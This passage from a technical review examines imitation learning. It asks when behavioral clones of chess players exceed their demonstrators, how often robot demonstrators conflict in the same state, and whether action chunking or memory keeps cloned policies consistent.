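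They also describe two cases where this works: a single expert who sometimes acts at random, and a group whose members each know a different part of the subject and guess elsewhere. For example, suppose three people each know a different third of the answers to a test with four options per question, and guess the rest. Each scores 50% on average. On every question, the pooled probability of the right answer is (1 + 1/4 + 1/4)/3, or 50%, and each wrong answer gets about 17%, so a clone that takes the most likely answer gets everything right.

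### Chess networks with a rating limit

To test the theory, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained three networks on the text of human chess games from the website Lichess. The networks learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively, and none received the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then estimated each network's rating from 300 games against three levels of the chess engine Stockfish.

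At a temperature of 0.001, the networks with limits of 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500, well above anyone in their training data. They did not exceed their limits at high temperatures. The network with a limit of 1500 never exceeded its limit.

The researchers also looked for the source of the improvement in 100 games played by the network with the lowest limit. Compared with ordinary sampling, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move, from 37.8% to 40.0%. Much of this increase came from large gains in a few positions. That fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment, and that different players blunder in different ways.

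Zhang, Zhu and colleagues think the third network failed because its data were less varied. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, players' choices varied most in the data with the 1000 rating limit and least in the data with the 1500 limit. The researchers suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with added noise, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated one in the same way. Results from only three rating limits are limited evidence for this explanation. The networks were also small and had to infer the position from a list of moves, so they may have been unable to play much above 1500 whatever their data contained.

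A gain from lowering the temperature also doesn't prove that a network has combined different people's knowledge. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) reports that sharpening the move probabilities of a chess network that had not learned from human games raised its rating by 361 points. Random sampling sometimes picks unlikely, bad moves, and a lower temperature makes this rarer whether or not the network learned from many people. Part of the gain in *Transcendence* may therefore resemble the "clean-up effect" in the flight study, where the learning program removed one pilot's own inconsistencies.

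### Experts who speak about what they know

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the main follow-up, used simulated experts whose knowledge the researchers could control. The researchers created a network of facts about fictional people and places, gave each expert a partly wrong version, and trained a language model on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. The experts' wrong answers were scattered, so the right answer was usually the most common one. At a temperature of 1, the model was about as accurate as a single expert.

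Abreu and colleagues then dropped the assumption that everyone contributes equally to every topic. Suppose a lawyer and a cook each give the right answer 90% of the time in their own field and 30% in the other's. If each supplies 80% of the records in their own field, a clone that samples is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of the time in both. On a test covering both fields equally, each person scores only 60%. The clone beats both of them without a low temperature. (It still earns no more than the average in its training data, because 78% of the recorded answers were right in the first place.)

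For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that a clone that samples can beat both only if

average of [(rₐ − r_b) × (gₐ − g_b)] > 0

where r is how well each expert does on a question and g is the probability that a record of that question comes from them. In other words, people have to contribute more where they are better. In the simulations, models reached almost perfect accuracy even when each expert knew 1% of the facts, provided that there were enough experts and they mostly wrote about what they knew.

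This condition can easily fail when people's own actions determine which situations they meet. In the earlier example, the careless driver supplied nearly all the records from the gravel verge because a better driver rarely ends up there. The clone therefore relies mostly on the careless driver's behavior on the verge, even though that is where it most needs the better driver's example.

Abreu and colleagues also asked questions that no single expert could answer, because each required facts from two different experts. The model answered 34% of these correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut based on which facts occurred together, and over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. A composite can therefore sometimes go beyond voting, although so far the evidence comes from fictional facts and experts that the researchers designed.

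### How strong the Maia networks are

The nine original Maia chess networks, each trained on 12 million games from one 100-point rating band, provide a test of this view with real people. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues state that each network plays above its band, and they describe facing Maia 1100 as "more like playing a committee of 1100-rated players", whose idiosyncratic mistakes average out. The committee in effect votes, since the networks always play the same move in a given position, according to *maia chess*, the project's code page.

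Maia 1100 is clearly stronger than the players it copies. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives its rating in blitz (fast games) as 1487. A later Lichess profile lists 1432 in blitz, 1513 in the slower rapid games and 1582 in classical ones. But the committee explanation can't account for Maia 1900, which is weaker than the players it copies. Lichess rated it at only about 1750 to 1760 in rapid games, roughly 150 points below them.

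Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) measured strength more systematically in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*. They built a network called Allie that copies players of all levels and takes the desired rating as an input. Versions of Allie and Maia played 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people on Lichess. The table shows the rating at which each version performed.

| Agent | Against 1100-rated players | Against 2500-rated players |
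|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the network closest to the opponent's rating | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, set to the opponent's rating, sampling its moves | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, always set to 2500, playing the most likely move | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, set to the opponent's rating, with search | 1196 | 2528 |

Against weak players, the version that samples is close to the level it copies, as the theory predicts, while Maia is about 150 points above it. Against strong players, every agent without search falls short by at least 240 points, including the one that always plays the most likely move. *ChessMimic* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a clone of players rated around 1200 and a clone of players rated around 2000 were about 650 points apart, rather than 800, when they played each other. Clones therefore seem to narrow the range of human skill from both ends.

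The shortfall at the top is probably because strong players calculate many moves ahead, and a network that has learned only which moves they chose can't always reproduce that reasoning. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues added a search through possible continuations, which ran longer in positions where people would think longer, and Allie's performance against 2500-rated players rose to 2528. *Matilda* found something similar in move prediction, where adding a chess engine's analysis improved on Maia-3 by about 0.5% for players rated 2500 to 2800 and by 21.9% for those above 3000.

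Voting may not explain all of Maia's advantage over weak players either. CSSLab (2020), which built Maia, left out moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. Johnson found that people blunder on 8.5% of moves when they have over two minutes left and on 15.0% when they have under five seconds. Maia therefore copies people who are under less time pressure, and would tend to beat them in fast games even if it sampled its moves. The public Maia bots also use prepared openings. These differences make it hard to say how many of the extra points come from canceling mistakes.

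### When the most common action is wrong

The jury theorem assumes independent errors, but chess mistakes are partly shared. When a player makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts that exact move more than 25% of the time. CSSLab had thought weak players might instead mix good moves with random, unpredictable blunders. Anderson and colleagues show a position with a tempting but wrong pawn move. According to the networks, players stop making this move at a rating of around 1500, so a vote among players below that level would choose the mistake.

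Even a few such traps limit what voting can achieve. Suppose that in three quarters of positions, each player finds the right move 80% of the time. The remaining quarter are traps, where only 40% of players find the right move and the other 60% all make the same mistake. Each player is then right 70% of the time overall. The most common move in a very large crowd is right in the ordinary positions and wrong in every trap, so it is right 75% of the time. Without the traps, it would be right almost 100% of the time. More games from the same players won't raise this limit, because most of them will still make the same mistake in each trap.

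Majority voting also fails when only a few people know the right answer. One expert among ten demonstrators is outvoted whenever the other nine agree on a different action, however reliable the expert is. Counting actions alone doesn't solve this, but a rating or identity label can help, because the developer can then have the policy act like the expert. It can also help if the expert supplies most of the records for difficult situations.

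A vote can also combine good actions into a bad plan, as with the three valid training plans whose majority vote has no rest day. This is less of a problem in chess because the board shows the result of every earlier move, so a policy can often continue well from a plan it did not start. Improvements in chess are therefore weak evidence about tasks in which the parts of a plan have to match and the present situation doesn't show which plan is under way.

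### A stronger player can be a worse model of people

Researchers usually score models of human chess by how often their most likely move matches the one the person played. *Chessformer* reports 57.1% for Maia-3. This measure can favor a policy that makes too few mistakes. Suppose that in every position people play a sound move 85% of the time and make each of three blunders 5% of the time. A policy that always plays the sound move matches them 85% of the time and never blunders. A policy that samples moves with the same probabilities as people blunders as often as they do, but it matches the move played only 0.85² + 3 × 0.05² = 73% of the time.

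*Otter* (2026) introduces another model of human chess and reports that the model, like all earlier ones, systematically underpredicts blunders. The paper attributes this to the rarity of blunders in the training data. Rarity alone shouldn't bias the probabilities of a model trained to maximize log-likelihood, but a rare mistake will almost never be the single most likely move.

A policy that leaves out its sources' mistakes can suit someone who wants good advice, but not someone training an agent to work with people. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) paired strong chess agents with weaker partners, and mostly used Maia 1100 to represent players at around the 20th percentile of skill. *ChessArena* (2025) puts the same network at about 1600, roughly the level of an average player. An agent trained with such a partner may come to rely on skill that a real 1100-rated player lacks.

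Simulated traffic has a similar problem. If 2% of drivers brake too late at a certain junction, a simulated driver that always takes the most common action will never brake late there. An automated car could then pass every test at that junction without encountering a late-braking driver, the kind it most needs to avoid.

Forecasts of human choice need the right spread as well as the right average. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) tested Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. With the temperature set to zero, Centaur's average performance was similar to people's, but its behavior became much more repetitive and its scores split into two clusters.

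Sampling restores some of the missing variety, but it doesn't guarantee the right level of skill, as Allie's results against strong players show. To correct the skill level of simulated grandmasters, Hanna adjusted their move probabilities until they played at a strength comparable to humans. This reduced the differences between the players but didn't remove them. Search has had mixed effects on how well models predict human moves. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) found that it made Maia's predictions worse, while Zhang, Jacob and colleagues found that it improved Allie's predictions for players rated 2300 and above.

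## How often real demonstrators conflict in the same situation

A policy that can represent several modes has an advantage only if the training data contain them. Cyclists who steer to different sides conflict only if they are passing the same bollard. Two recent studies looked for such conflicts in standard robot datasets and found few, although many roboticists have assumed that human demonstrations are full of them.

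### The same network with and without a distribution

Earlier comparisons often gave the generative policy a more modern network than the regression policy. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) removed this difference by training the same networks as both flow and regression policies on 28 benchmarks, including robomimic, Push-T, a simulated kitchen and LIBERO (a set of tasks with written instructions). To turn a flow network into a regression policy, they fixed its noise input at zero and trained it to output the action directly.

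Flow and regression policies performed about equally on most tasks. Flow was more than 5% better on only a handful, which required high precision. One was Tool-Hang, a robomimic task with a tight insertion. The choice of network usually mattered more than the choice between flow and regression.

Pan and colleagues then drew 64 actions from a flow policy in each situation and had the robot carry out their mean. If the actions had formed two clusters, the mean would have fallen between them. But using the mean instead of sampled actions lowered the score only slightly, from 0.97 to 0.95 on Push-T, from 0.99 to 0.97 in the kitchen, and from 0.80 to 0.76 on Tool-Hang.

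This test shows that the trained policies had no widely separated modes, but it is weaker evidence about the people they learned from. Zhang and colleagues found that a diffusion policy can settle on one direction in Push-T even when the data are perfectly balanced, and averaging the actions of a policy that always goes clockwise still gives a clockwise action. When Pan and colleagues sampled Push-T actions from a symmetrical position, every action went to the same side.

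Their next test dealt with the data directly. They ran a trained flow policy with its noise fixed at zero, so that it always did the same thing in the same situation, and recorded its behavior as a new dataset. Flow policies trained on this dataset succeeded in 72% of runs and regression policies in 64%, so flow must have some advantage unrelated to conflict. With the original human data, however, the figures were 78% and 58%. The gap shrank from 20 points to 8, so conflict or randomness in the human data could account for more than half of it. (The new data may also have been easier to fit for other reasons.)

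### A policy that guesses twice

Pan and colleagues attribute the rest of flow's advantage to the way it builds an action in several steps, with a training target for each step and noise added during training. To test this, they designed a policy with only two steps. It guesses an action from the situation, then guesses again after seeing a slightly reduced copy of its first guess. Training minimizes

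(π(s, 0) − a)² + (π(s, 0.9a + 0.1z) − a)²

where a is the recorded action and z is random noise. The network also receives a number that tells it which guess it is making. In training, the second guess starts from a noisy version of the correct action, so the network learns to repair small errors. When the policy acts, it adds no noise and uses 0.9 times its first guess.

On Tool-Hang, with one of the networks, regression succeeded in 46% of runs, flow in 66% and the two-step policy in 74%. The two-step policy needed both its noise and its second step to do this well, as its success rate fell to 54% without the second step and 33% without the noise. The researchers also found that, in unfamiliar situations, the flow and two-step policies chose actions closer to combinations of what the experts had done in similar situations, though they do not know why.

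The two-step policy cannot choose between modes. At the bollard, its first prediction is 0, halfway between −1 and +1, and its second is also 0 because nothing favors either side. On LIBERO, this policy averaged 92.7% across the four groups of tasks, against 92.4% for flow and 90.6% for regression with squared error. If conflicts were common in the benchmarks, it should have done much worse than flow.

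Comparing Robomimic's single-operator and six-operator datasets gives a closer look at the effect of pooling demonstrators. The table shows Pan and colleagues' results on the square-nut task, averaged over three networks, for policies that received the positions of objects.

| Demonstrations | Flow | Two-step | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| One experienced operator | 92% | 92% | 87% |
| Six operators | 76% | 78% | 65% |

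Regression lost more than flow when the data came from six people, as expected if some of their actions conflicted. But flow also lost 17 points, and the two-step policy did slightly better than flow with the pooled data. When the policies received camera images instead, flow and regression both lost about 19 points. Mode averaging therefore can't explain most of the drop.

### Counting modes in the recordings

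Datres and colleagues estimated the number of modes from the demonstrations themselves, without relying on a trained policy. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a recorded state and find similar states in other demonstrations of the same task, taking at most one from each.
2. Collect the next 10 or 30 actions after each of these states, and compress each sequence to two numbers.
3. Fit a mixture of bell curves to the states and action sequences together, then use it to estimate the distribution of actions at exactly the chosen state.
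4. Count the peaks in that distribution, ignoring any with less than 2.5% of the probability.

The third step matters because similar states are not identical. Suppose all drivers follow the same rule and steer back harder the further they are from the center of the lane. Their actions will still differ at slightly different positions. Modeling how the action depends on position keeps these differences from being counted as disagreement.

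The researchers checked the method on four artificial navigation tasks with 2, 4, 16 and 16 known routes, and it gave 2.00, 4.00, 15.97 and 15.92. They then applied it to robot data, averaging over states sampled from each dataset.

| Dataset | Modes over the next 10 actions | Modes over the next 30 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| LIBERO | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Meta-World (50 simulated arm tasks) | 1.04 | 1.07 |
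| Pushing two blocks | 1.14 | 1.16 |
| Kitchen | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| Surgical tissue grasping | 1.47 | 2.27 |

The last dataset is the surgical task, which was deliberately recorded with two strategies. Regression failed every time on this task, but a policy that used only one side usually succeeded. On the other datasets, regression was competitive with flow. It scored higher on LIBERO (94% versus 92%) and Meta-World (58% versus 34%), but lower on Push-T with position data (0.72 versus 0.83).

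The measured rate of conflict depends on the time horizon, because demonstrators who eventually diverge may start out the same way. Two cyclists can follow the same line for ten pedal strokes and be on opposite sides of a bollard after thirty. The most relevant horizon is roughly the length of the action chunk that the policy predicts. But a longer horizon doesn't always reveal more modes. The Push-T estimate fell at a longer horizon, perhaps because long sequences vary in so many small ways that separate peaks merge.

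The averages can also hide important conflicts. Suppose a ride past ten bollards takes 300 steps, and riders disagree only at the step where they begin to turn before each bollard. The average number of modes is then 310/300, or 1.03, the same as for LIBERO, but a regression policy would still hit the first bollard. The low estimates are persuasive mainly because regression also performs well on most of these datasets.

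A measure for individual states would show where the conflicts are. *MOSS* (2026), which describes a method for training flow policies, compares states with similar observations and similar earlier actions. It calculates

strength = B / (B + βW + δ)

where B is how much future actions vary between modes, W is how much they vary within each mode, β sets the importance of W, and δ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. With β = 1 and δ close to zero, equally common modes at −1 and +1 with a variance of 0.04 around each give 1/1.04, or 0.96. Moving the modes to −0.1 and +0.1 gives 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. In the study's robot data, the predicted strength peaked where behaviors separated and fell once the robot had committed to one of them.

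### Why so few conflicts appear

The operators may agree, since only six people recorded robomimic's pooled data and a simple task may have one obvious solution. Researchers who need a clear conflict often have to create it. *MARS Policy* (2026), for example, used 50 demonstrations of pushing an orange block and 50 of pushing a purple one, all recorded from the same starting pose. Before each demonstration, the researchers moved the arm to a random point and back to reduce the influence of its previous motion.

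Operators can differ even when the task and setting are the same. *TRIP-Bag* (2026) describes a portable system for recording two-armed robot tasks, including splitting an egg. Each participant brought the arms together in a different zone. The same person's zone also shifted between locations, largely because the equipment stood at a different height, which changed the operator's posture.

Differences like these may prevent conflicts in the data by revealing who is operating the robot. If one person always works further to the left, the arms' positions identify that person almost as well as a name would. The background can do the same if each operator records in a different room. A regression policy could then copy each operator separately without an identity label, though it would be harder to predict which operator the policy would copy in a new room.

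A more general explanation is that detailed observations rarely repeat. The position data for Push-T contain 24 numbers. Splitting each number's range in half gives 2²⁴, or about 17 million, combinations, but the dataset has only 206 demonstrations. Real demonstrations occupy a small part of this space, but two people may still make opposite choices without being recorded in nearly the same situation. A network can fit both choices by switching sharply between them as the observation changes.

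The kitchen data fit this explanation. The 566 demonstrations complete four subtasks in various orders, and Pan and colleagues found that regression policies used about as wide a range of orders as flow policies. A regression policy always does the same thing given the same observation, so small differences between observations must have led it to different orders. When the researchers disturbed the robot slightly, the policy's next action changed by 12 to 14 times the size of the disturbance in the kitchen, but by less than twice its size in Push-T and Tool-Hang.

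Datres and colleagues' results for pushing two blocks are similar. Their regression policy completed nearly all the pushes, and the entropy of its completed sequences was 0.98 bits, close to the 1 bit that an even split between two orders would give. The policy had kept the demonstrators' variety, although the method found only 1.14 to 1.16 modes per state.

In *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of sparse data with an artificial demonstrator that always chose evenly among four kinds of action. Each situation consisted of 16 numbers, only one of which mattered. They compared two datasets, each containing 1,000 of the demonstrator's actions. When the dataset had 1,000 situations with one action in each, a diffusion policy learned only one kind of action per training situation.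 When it had 10 situations with 100 actions in each, the policy learned all four kinds and used them about equally.

With 100,000 situations and one action in each, the policy again learned all four. If robot datasets behave similarly, conflicts that hardly affect a policy today could matter more as the datasets grow.

Sparse data can explain both the policies' lack of modes and the low counts in the recordings. With few close neighbors, the counting method has little chance of finding a second mode. Collapse during training is a good explanation for the policies' lack of modes, including the one-sided Push-T samples, but it doesn't explain the low counts, because Datres and colleagues' counts do not depend on a trained policy.

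Pooling can still do harm. Guo and colleagues' mixed sets needed extra demonstrations, perhaps because of differences in speed rather than separate modes. Shi and colleagues' speed correction helped a lot when data were scarce. With 15 demonstrations for fine-tuning, it raised the score for making a sandwich from 0.35 to 0.52 and for wiping a table from 0.38 to 0.53.

Imprecise equipment can also make operators look more different than they are. *The Missing Touch* (2026) pooled demonstrations from several operators, aligned the runs in time, and measured the distance between every pair. The runs varied significantly less when operators could feel the shape of the contact between robot and object. If the differences came only from deliberate choices of strategy, better feedback probably wouldn't have reduced them. But these distances measure total spread, so they can't show whether the runs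 form separate groups.

### Asking several people to continue from the same state

The most direct way to measure conflict is to return the robot and its surroundings to exactly the same state and ask for another demonstration. Chew Chia and colleagues did this with an automatic planner that unloaded boxes from a simulated truck. At randomly selected states, they asked the planner for ten continuations instead of one. In one example, ten samples from a policy trained on this data covered three of the four available grasps, while ten from a policy trained on the same number of ordinary records all approached the same grasp. Collecting the data this way took about 30 times as much computing.

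To measure how often human operators conflict, researchers would need several people to each make several attempts from the same states, drawn from an existing dataset. Repeated attempts would show whether each person keeps to one route. If so, labeling each demonstration with the operator's name could resolve the conflict. The starting states should include the points where runs begin to separate, because a random sample may miss them.

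| Explanation for the low counts | What operators would do from the same state | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Operators agree | Take the same route | Adding operators reveals no new routes |
| Observations rarely repeat | Split between routes | The estimated number of modes rises as the dataset grows |
| Observations reveal the operator | Split between routes | A classifier can identify the operator from the original observations |
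| Operators differ mainly in speed or precision | Follow one route at different speeds or with different errors | Aligning the runs in time, or improving the equipment, reduces the differences |

Researchers could compare demonstrators' choices with actions sampled from a trained policy to see whether training had removed any modes, or distinct ways of acting. *Learning Robust Visuomotor Policies via Dynamics Alignment* (2025) made a similar comparison on three real-world tasks, drawing 100 action chunks from each policy in each state. On all three, an ordinary diffusion policy matched the demonstrators' mode counts less closely than the paper's new method did. But the study estimated the demonstrators' modes from existing recordings, so it may have missed conflicts between people who were never recorded in similar states.

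No one appears to have published the repeated-state measurement for a large dataset from many human operators. Datres and colleagues leave open whether large real-robot datasets have as few modes as the simulated benchmarks, and Chew Chia and colleagues leave open whether the data used to train large robot models is sparse enough to hide its modes. Shi and colleagues used AgiBot World, which has over a million recorded runs on one type of robot. They measured how correcting for speed changed performance, but not how many routes different operators would take from the same state.

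## Whether memory or longer plans keep an agent consistent

In theory, a policy that remembers the whole run and copies its data exactly behaves as if it had picked one demonstrator at the start and followed that person to the end. A policy that carries out actions in chunks gets some of the same consistency, though more crudely, because it can't switch plans partway through a chunk. In experiments so far, chunks have worked more reliably than memory.

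### Scripted demonstrations without a data limit

A policy that fails after learning from a few hundred human demonstrations may simply need more of them. Park and Levine ruled this out by building OCBench, a set of simulated robot tasks in which a script replaces the human demonstrator. For each run, the script chooses random points for the arm to pass through as it grasps, lifts and carries an object, and joins them with a smooth curve. It also varies the grip, speed and strategy, and occasionally makes a mistake and recovers. The script can produce 200,000 steps per second, so the policies could keep training on new runs.

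On two tasks, placing a block and moving a Tower of Hanoi disk, policies that chose one action at a time from the current state almost always failed, while policies that committed to 25 actions at a time, or half a second of movement, worked. The training data was unlimited, so neither a shortage of data nor overfitting explains the difference.

The researchers then made the script draw a new plan at every step, so earlier steps no longer helped predict what it would do next. This narrowed the gap between the two kinds of policy but did not close it. Hidden plans therefore explain some of the benefit of chunks, but probably not all.

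Policies performed worse when Park and Levine gave them the previous 24 states as well as the present one, even though memory should also have helped with the hidden plans. The policies with memory fitted the data better, with a lower training loss and smaller errors in their predicted actions. But the loss measures how well a policy continues the demonstrator's runs, and it doesn't cover the histories that only the policy itself produces.

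### New decisions from old observations

A common explanation for why chunks work is that every decision is another chance to make an error. With ten-step chunks, a 200-step task needs only 20 decisions, so errors have fewer chances to build up.

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with **delayed policies**, which make a new decision at every step but base it on what the robot observed several steps earlier. The table shows success rates for policies trained on human demonstrations, using the best chunk length or delay for each set of tasks.

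| Tasks | One step at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 LIBERO tasks | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Square nut | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Tool-Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

On the LIBERO tasks, the delayed policies made as many decisions as the one-step policies and still did better than chunks. Chunks therefore can't have worked there by reducing the number of decisions.

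Pauses help explain why an old observation can be useful. In one LIBERO task, the demonstrator reaches a drawer handle, waits for several steps and then pulls. The camera image hardly changes during the wait, so a one-step policy can't use it to time the pull. A policy that uses the image from ten steps earlier can. At first that image shows the arm still approaching the handle, and when it shows the arm at the handle, ten steps have passed and it is time to pull. Across the 90 tasks, the observation from ten steps earlier predicted the demonstrator's action better than the current one did, which suggests that people were not responding only to what was in front of them.

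The result does not rule out compounding errors altogether. Lazzati and colleagues prove that delay can slow the growth of errors, because the robot had usually drifted less when the earlier observation was made. In their worst case, a one-step policy's error grows in proportion to 2ᴴ over H steps. With chunks or delays of k steps, the bound grows in proportion to (k + 1)^(H/k). Over 20 steps, the factor is about a million for the one-step policy and 121 when k is 10. They also found little relationship between how much a delay improved prediction on a task and how much chunks improved success, so pauses and other hidden timing can't be the whole explanation either.

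A fixed delay was much worse than chunks on Tool-Hang, but choosing the delay at random at each step worked nearly as well as chunks. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that a chunking policy works like a group of predictors, each using an observation of a different age. Park and Levine also got strong results with random delays, though chunks did better. Park and Levine's robot runs at 50 steps per second, and Lazzati and colleagues found that delayed policies couldn't match chunks at 50 to 60 steps per second.

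These experiments are better evidence about timing than about choosing between alternatives. Near a bollard, a delayed policy would act on an observation from before the turn, when both sides were still open, and could pick a different side at each step. Lazzati and colleagues report that their policies showed little sign of separate modes, so this switching may have been rare.

### Why memory can fail

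A policy with memory may learn to copy its own last action. Suppose a driver waits ten seconds at a red light, and the recording has 50 steps per second. The rule "repeat the last action" correctly predicts 499 of the next 500 actions and is wrong only when the driver releases the brake. A policy that learned this rule would have a very low loss but would never drive off. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) identified the general problem, in which a policy relies on something that predicts the demonstrator's actions without causing them. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) singled out reliance on the previous action as a widespread case of this problem.

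A policy with memory may also have to act on histories unlike those in its training data. If each of 20 steps can go in only two recognizably different ways, there are over a million possible histories, and the demonstrations contain few of them. *BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot adding two spoonfuls of sugar to coffee. If the robot misses the spoon several times, its history looks unlike any demonstration, even though the misses don't change how much sugar is in the coffee.

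In one study, a simulated robot had to enter a seven-digit code and remember how many buttons it had pressed. Training the network to predict this number made it more accurate on new demonstrations but less accurate on the robot's own runs, and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. So the network had the right information but had learned to extract it in a way that worked only for the demonstrator's histories.

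Predicting longer chunks of actions helped, even when the robot carried out only part of each chunk. Sobol Mark and colleagues also had a vision-language model pick out a few important moments, such as each button press, and gave the policy only those moments as its history. This leaves out the missed attempts that make a history unfamiliar to the policy. On real robots, success rates were up to 70% higher than with the best alternative.

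The remaining problem arises when the demonstrator knew something the agent doesn't. Suppose a courier learns by phone which of two equally likely houses, A or B, is expecting a parcel. Someone at the right house answers each ring with probability 1/2, and nobody answers at the other. In the recordings, the courier always goes to the right house and rings until someone answers. The agent learns from these recordings but doesn't get the phone call.

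The clone picks A at random, so A is right with probability 1/2. But in the recordings, every courier who went to A had been told to go there. If the clone treats its own choice of A as evidence, as it would a courier's, it acts as if A were certainly right. Every recorded courier who got no answer rang again, so the clone keeps ringing and never leaves, even in the half of its runs when it is at the wrong house.

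The clone should ignore its own choice as evidence and learn only from what happens next. After n unanswered rings, the probability that A is right is

(1/2)ⁿ / [(1/2)ⁿ + 1]

| Unanswered rings | Probability of A if the clone's choice counts as evidence | Correct probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 33% |
| 2 | 100% | 20% |
| 3 | 100% | 11% |

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this error a self-delusion and illustrate it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. They solve it by treating the agent's own actions as interventions, which affect what happens next but are not evidence about earlier hidden facts. If the clone then chose a house in proportion to the correct probabilities, it would go to B two thirds of the time after one unanswered ring. But calculating those probabilities requires a model of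 what the demonstrator knew and how that knowledge affected their actions, which the recordings alone don't provide.

In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) call the resulting behavior "latching", a naive repetition of past actions. They prove that an agent that practices the task itself can learn to recover from early mistakes. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues instead propose hiding some of the task information from the demonstrator, who then has to explore. A courier who hadn't received the phone call would ring at A a few times and then try B, and the clone needs to copy that behavior.

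The same inference is harmless when the hidden difference between demonstrators is a preference. A cyclist clone that passes one bollard on the left can safely keep imitating the left-hand cyclist, because passing on the left isn't a mistake. But choosing house A doesn't make it the parcel's correct address. Whether a policy should treat its past actions as evidence therefore depends on why the demonstrators acted differently, and the actions alone may not reveal the reason.

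### When memory works

In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that these problems are not inevitable. They trained policies to pick up a table leg and screw it into a tabletop. When the demonstrations came from a script that responded only to the current and previous observations, replanning at every step worked best. When they added hidden pauses and a random number of alignment attempts, policies with a short memory again needed to commit to longer plans.

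With 1,000 demonstrations from the script with hidden behavior, policies with a longer memory, covering 12 to 20 recent observations, reached 93.2% success when they replanned after fewer than four actions. The best policy with only two observations reached 90.6% and carried out six actions at a time. With 200 of these demonstrations, policies with a long memory still did poorly when they replanned after fewer than four actions.

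The difference was larger on a real robot that had to tip exactly one pill out of a bottle. Each entry in the table comes from 20 trials, so the percentages are imprecise.

| Observations the policy received | Replanning every 2 actions | Every 4 actions | Every 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| 8 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 12 | 75% | 70% | 60% |

It is unclear why memory helped here but hurt in OCBench. Zeng and colleagues trained their policies to predict 15 actions even if the robot carried out only one or two, which may have made the policies less likely to copy their last action. The histories also covered different lengths of time, with 20 observations spanning two seconds on the table task and 25 states spanning only half a second in OCBench. A short history may be enough for a policy to learn to copy its last action but not enough to show which plan it is following.

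### How long a commitment has to last

A chunk preserves a choice if it lasts until the situation shows which choice the policy made. When a cyclist passes a bollard, the chunk must last until the bicycle is clearly to one side. For a pause, it must begin before the wait and continue until the wait ends.

The timing of replanning therefore matters as well as the length of each plan. Suppose a pause lasts ten steps, and the policy makes a new plan every 25 steps, at moments unrelated to the pause. The chance that it replans during the pause is 10/25, or 40%. Lengthening the plans to 50 steps reduces this to 20%. If the policy does replan during the pause, it may wait too long or move too soon.

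Longer chunks make an agent slower to react when the world changes. An agent cycling at 18 km/h that committed to a half-second plan just before a child stepped onto the path would travel 2.5 meters before responding. Smaller disturbances add up too. *DREAM-Chunk* (2026) explains that random changes can make the later actions in a chunk different from what the policy would now choose.

Liu, Hamid and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional Decoding*, measured the trade-off in a simple simulation where the demonstrator moved along a line and paused for several steps halfway. When every move succeeded, ten-step chunks reproduced the pauses exactly. When 20% of moves failed at random, five-step chunks were best, and at 40%, replanning at every step was best.

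They found the same pattern in Push-T when they added random noise to the robot's movements.

| Noise level | Carry out the chunk | Replan at every step | Replan, favoring the previous plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.0% | 48.9% | 54.4% |
| 1.0 | 26.9% | 38.3% | 45.3% |
| 1.5 | 13.0% | 29.5% | 31.7% |

The last column shows their compromise, in which the policy draws several possible plans at each step and favors those close to the one it was already following. It also compares them with plans from a better-trained and a worse-trained version of itself. This recovered some of the lost consistency but didn't do as well as chunks when there was no noise. The best balance between quick reactions and consistency can also change within a task. *Temporal Action Selection for Action Chunking* (2025) gives the example of assembling furniture, where the relative importance of the two shifts between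 positioning, grasping, inserting and screwing.

### A plan for one run is not a lasting habit

The OCBench script draws a new plan for each run, so its data contain no lasting differences between demonstrators. Zeng and colleagues likewise say they did not explicitly study conflicts from combining different demonstrations. Liu and colleagues list both subgoals and handedness among the hidden influences on a demonstrator, although a subgoal may last only a few seconds and handedness lasts for years.

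A chunk can carry an agent through a subgoal without making its habits consistent from one subgoal to the next. On a path with ten bollards, a chunk that covers one bollard prevents swerving, but the policy may still choose a different side at the next. If each chunk covered two bollards and kept to one side, the policy would make five independent choices. It would match one of the two consistent cyclists in 1 run out of 16, compared with 1 in 512 when it chooses separately at every bollard. The policy would match one of them every time only if a single chunk covered the whole path, and then the agent couldn't respond to anything along the way.

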